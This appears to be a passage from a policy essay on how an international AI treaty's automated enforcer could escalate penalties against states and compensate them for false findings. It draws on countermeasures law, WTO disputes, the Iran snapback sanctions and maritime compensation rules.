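The early steps on such a ladder produce evidence as well as pressure. In the earlier example of a network that checks 10,000 events a year in one state, a century of monitoring produces about ten true alerts and 1,000 false ones. Suppose the enforcer sends a query after every alert, and the state fails to give a satisfactory answer for 90% of the true alerts and 10% of the false ones. Inspectors follow up the unexplained alerts with visits, and find incriminating material for 80% of the true alerts and 1% of the false ones. A second laboratory then tests that material and confirms the finding for all of the remaining true alerts and 20% of the remaining false ones.

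| Step | Probability of a violation needed | Probability reached in the example | Real violations per century | False alerts per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 0.5% | 1% | 9.9 | 1,000 |
| On-site inspection | 5% | 8% | 8.9 | 100 |
| Suspension of benefits | 50% | 88% | 7.1 | 1 |
| Heavy tariffs | 95% | 97% | 7.1 | 0.2 |

Under the threshold formula, each step requires a higher probability than the last because a mistake would do more harm. Each year, an innocent state would answer ten queries and host one unnecessary inspection, but it would wrongly face heavy tariffs only once in 500 years. These figures assume that errors at different steps are independent, which they would not be if a rival had planted the incriminating material.

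A query also warns a guilty state, which can clean up before inspectors arrive, as Iran did when it altered the Kalaye workshop in 2003. The draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It lets a party skip the milder steps in an emergency and attack on "credible evidence". The party that wants to attack decides whether there is an emergency, and the council reviews the attack only afterwards. The draft also treats any unauthorised AI development above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. A state could therefore face an attack because one of its companies had underestimated the size of a training run.

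### Countermeasures and the risk of being wrong

When one state freezes another's assets or blocks its goods, it often breaks an agreement of its own. International law may excuse this as a *countermeasure*, an otherwise unlawful act by a wronged state to make the wrongdoer comply. The International Law Commission's commentary, *Countermeasures*, explains the conditions. The wronged state must first demand compliance and offer to negotiate, although it may act sooner if its rights are in urgent danger. It may not use force or violate fundamental human rights, and its response must be proportionate. It must also suspend the measure if the violation has stopped and the two sides have submitted the dispute in good faith to a court that can make binding decisions.

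States must choose reversible countermeasures as far as possible, because the purpose is to restore compliance. The commentary says that irreparable damage could amount to punishment, which the rules do not allow. But even a mild measure can have permanent effects. For example, if a state withholds advance notice of a military exercise, giving notice afterwards is useless.

A sanction can be unlawful even when the accusation behind it is true. Hungary abandoned its part of a joint dam project on the Danube, and Czechoslovakia responded by diverting most of the river. In 1997 the ICJ held that Hungary had broken the treaty but that the diversion was disproportionate and therefore unlawful.

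According to *Countermeasures*, a state that retaliates on its own judgement "acts at its peril". If the accused state did nothing wrong, the retaliation is itself a violation, even if the accuser honestly believed the evidence. This gives governments a strong reason to check the evidence before they retaliate.

Sanctions against a state can give its companies claims of their own. Mexico defended a tax on certain sweetened drinks as a countermeasure against the United States. In 2008 a tribunal rejected this defence in a case brought by an American company, because the company had its own rights under the countries' trade agreement and Mexico had not established an American violation. An automated enforcer that suspended a trade treaty could leave states owing money to foreign companies, even if it had correctly found a violation.

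### Tariffs after arbitration

Before a member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) can retaliate against another, it must win its case and give the loser time to comply. If the loser still does not comply, the winner may ask to raise tariffs by an amount that matches the harm it is suffering, and an arbitrator settles any dispute about that amount. The WTO then grants permission unless every member, including the one asking, agrees to refuse it.

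The United States began its case against European subsidies for the aircraft maker Airbus in 2004. It received permission in 2019 to impose tariffs on $7.5 billion of trade a year. In 2020, the European Union won permission to impose tariffs on about $4 billion of trade a year over American support for Boeing. The two sides agreed in 2021 to suspend their tariffs for five years.

The suspension shows that governments can remove tariffs quickly, but it did not compensate businesses for their losses. For about 17 months, American importers paid an extra 25% on single malt Scotch whisky, whose makers had nothing to do with aircraft subsidies. The Scotch Whisky Association put the lost exports at more than £600 million.

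WTO retaliation protects innocent states well because it follows a judgment. However, it normally covers only continuing harm, so a state that breaks the rules during years of litigation faces no retaliation for those years if it complies at the end. Since December 2019, the WTO's Appellate Body has also had too few members to hear cases, so a losing state can often prevent retaliation by filing an appeal.

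### The return of UN sanctions on Iran

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Western governments thought Russia or China might veto any attempt to reimpose UN sanctions, so the negotiators made their return the default. Under the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015), any state in the deal could notify the Council of an issue that it *believed* was "significant non-performance". The sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. This is known as *snapback*.

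France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice in August 2025. On 19 September, four Security Council members voted to continue sanctions relief for Iran, nine voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. France said that IAEA reports showed Iran had exceeded all the deal's limits, while Iran denied any breach. A proposal to extend the relief failed by the same margin a week later, and the sanctions returned on 27 September.

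Snapback resembles automated enforcement because nobody had to vote for the penalty. But a government started the process, and it did not have to prove anything. The British representative told the Council that the resolution required only that a party give notification of what it believed. An automated enforcer could at least apply a standard of proof before the 30 days began.

Russia and China deny that the sanctions legally returned. Russia argued in March 2026 that the European states had lost the right to use snapback by violating the deal themselves, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*. Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reports that Russia also says the resolution expired on 18 October 2025.

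The dispute has weakened the penalty in practice. The Council authorised a panel of experts to monitor the sanctions but never approved its members, according to Siasat's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026). On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate. Two weeks later Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office insisted in *Despite these vetoes of the Panel of Experts’ mandate* that the sanctions were "fully in force". The United States now wants a separate multinational panel to monitor them, according to The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026).

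The negotiators had removed the veto over the penalty, but Russia and China could still refuse to comply and obstruct the bodies that supervise it. A treaty with an automated enforcer would need to specify who can start a case, whether a state that has broken the treaty loses that right, and who settles disputes about the enforcer's authority.

Snapback is also much easier to start than to reverse. The state that gave notice could cancel the process within the 30 days by telling the Council the issue was resolved. After that, lifting the sanctions requires a new resolution, which any permanent member can veto. If the accusation had been false, Iran would have needed its accusers' consent to end the penalty. A safer rule would make a penalty expire after, say, 90 days unless new evidence or a vote renewed it.

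### Compensation for mistakes

The clearest rules on compensation apply at sea. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a warship may board a foreign merchant ship on the high seas if it has reasonable grounds to suspect piracy or certain other offences. If the suspicion proves unfounded and the ship did nothing to justify it, the ship is entitled to compensation for any loss. A state that seizes a ship on suspicion of piracy, however, is liable only if it lacked adequate grounds.

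An automated enforcer should follow the rule for boarding ships, under which compensation can be owed even when there were adequate grounds for suspicion. An honest false positive may have such grounds, since three good sensors can all be wrong, and the accused state still bears the loss.

Guinea's arrest of the tanker *Saiga* in October 1997 shows how compensation can work. An international tribunal ordered the ship's release that December in return for a $400,000 bond, and Guinea let it go about three months later. In July 1999 the tribunal held the arrest unlawful and awarded about $2.1 million plus interest. Compensation took much longer for the tanker *Norstar*, which Spain detained at Italy's request in 1998. The same tribunal awarded Panama $285,000 for that detention in 2019.

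Arms control treaties offer limited remedies for abusive accusations. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Executive Council can block a challenge inspection as frivolous or abusive if three-quarters of its members agree within 12 hours. After an inspection, it also considers whether the request was abusive and whether the accuser should bear some of the cost. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, if the Executive Council rejects an inspection request as frivolous or abusive, it can charge the accuser for the preparations. It can also temporarily suspend the accuser's right to request inspections or sit on the Council.

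These provisions are meant to deter bad faith. They do not cover honest mistakes or require anyone to compensate an innocent state for a disrupted factory or an exposed secret.

If a treaty has no compensation clause, general international law may not require compensation for a mistaken penalty. A state that wrongly takes a countermeasure has broken a rule and owes reparation. But if all members agreed in advance to a penalty whenever the enforcer finds a violation, the penalty might be lawful even when the finding is false. The International Law Commission explains that a duty to compensate for a lawful act has to come from a separate obligation. Without such a clause, automation could therefore remove the legal risk that makes governments cautious.

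### Bonds and forged evidence

To make it more likely that compensation is paid, members could deposit money with a neutral bank before the enforcer starts work, and a review body could order payments from it after an error. When Iran and the United States ended the hostage crisis in 1981, they similarly put $1 billion of Iran's money into an account at a subsidiary of the Dutch central bank to pay American claimants who won before a new tribunal. Iran had to refill the account whenever it fell below $500 million, but the balance later stayed below that minimum for years. A treaty would therefore need a rule for members that stop refilling their deposits.

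Compensation should match proven losses. If it were more generous, a state could make itself look guilty, prove its innocence and profit. The law of the sea addresses this by denying compensation to a boarded ship whose own conduct justified the suspicion. But the enforcer should not treat every unexplained act as misconduct, or it could refuse to pay whenever a state had kept a legitimate secret.

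If a third party forged the evidence, the victim should not have to find the forger before receiving compensation. The fund could pay first and then recover the money from the forger, much as an insurer pays a customer and then pursues whoever caused the accident. If investigators never identified the forger, all members would share the loss, which is fairer than leaving it with the victim because all of them chose to rely on the enforcer.

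Recovering the money requires a finding against the alleged forger, and that finding could also be false. The treaty should therefore set at least as strict a standard of proof for it as for the original accusation. A forger outside the treaty has no bond to lose, so the members would have to seek reparation by other means.

Charging the state that supplied the false data would encourage it to protect its sensors. But if it had to pay for every honest error, it might stop sharing data. A reasonable compromise would be to charge it only for recklessness or deception and let the fund cover honest errors.

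### What a false finding costs under each system

Suppose a full penalty costs an innocent state $100 million a month. Investigators expose 60% of false findings after one month, another 25% after six months and another 10% after a year. A court overturns the remaining 5% after two years. Each penalty ends when the error comes to light.

An immediate system imposes the full penalty from the first day. Under a staged system, the state receives only queries in the first month. It then loses benefits worth $10 million a month through the sixth month and pays $50 million a month for the rest of the year. The full penalty starts in the second year.

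| Error exposed after | Share of false findings | Loss under the immediate system | Loss under the staged system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | $100 million | $0 |
| 6 months | 25% | $600 million | $50 million |
| 12 months | 10% | $1,200 million | $350 million |
| 24 months | 5% | $2,400 million | $1,550 million |
| **Average** | | **$450 million** | **$125 million** |

The staged system cuts the average loss by 72%. Most of the remaining loss comes from the few errors that last two years, so a fund with only enough money for an average case could not compensate those victims. The calculation assumes that investigators work equally fast under both systems, but they might feel less urgency when the penalty is mild.

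Staging helps guilty states too. A state that cheats for six months and then stops would lose $600 million under the immediate system but only $50 million under the staged one. If cheating were worth $300 million, only the immediate system would deter it.

Backdating could restore much of the deterrence. If a finding survived the first year, the enforcer could charge the full $100 million for every month of the violation, even if the state had already stopped. The cheating state would then lose $600 million. Applying the same rule to false findings that survived the first year would raise the average loss to an innocent state from $125 million to $168 million, still far below $450 million. A bond would make the backdated charge easier to collect.

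### Harms that money cannot undo

A military strike kills people and destroys equipment. The United States unfroze the bank accounts of the al-Shifa factory's owner, but the factory remained in ruins. Broad economic sanctions can also cause deaths, for example by reducing a country's supply of medicine.

An inspection can also do permanent harm. If inspectors see part of a warhead's design or copy an AI model, the accused state cannot make them forget the design or be sure that every copy has been deleted. The draft from If Anyone Builds It lets inspectors pass on only what is relevant to the treaty, and inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention accept limits on what they see. These limits reduce the risk but also make it easier for a guilty state to hide evidence.

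A country can lose its lead over a rival during a pause. Suppose the enforcer stops work on 10,000 AI chips for a week while inspectors visit. At a rental price of $3 per chip-hour, the lost computing time is worth about $5 million, which a bond could easily cover. But if a competitor used that week to finish an important system first, $5 million might be a small part of the loss. Pausing both countries' work during the inspection would protect the lead and remove a rival's reason to fabricate evidence. But a joint pause would also let a country that was behind stop the leader by triggering an alert against itself.

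### When a slow penalty comes too late

A tariff that reaches full strength in the second year comes too late to stop a weapon that takes three months to finish, so staged sanctions work best against the least serious violations. The problem is worst for AI, since a state could finish a forbidden training run in weeks and copy the resulting model to many places.

Part of the answer is to separate stopping an activity from punishing it. An enforcer could quickly seal a laboratory or pause a training run even if the probability of a violation is fairly low, because the work can usually resume. It could then wait for stronger evidence before imposing a penalty. Scher and colleagues propose stationing inspectors with large groups of AI chips at first, which would make pausing easier.

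A pause works only where the state has agreed to monitoring and cannot override the controls. If it has hidden the chips or expelled the inspectors, the remaining choices may be a sanction that is too slow or an attack. Governments might attack if they believed the danger was great enough, but they should make that decision themselves rather than leave it to an automated enforcer, because nobody could reverse a mistaken attack or compensate the people it killed.
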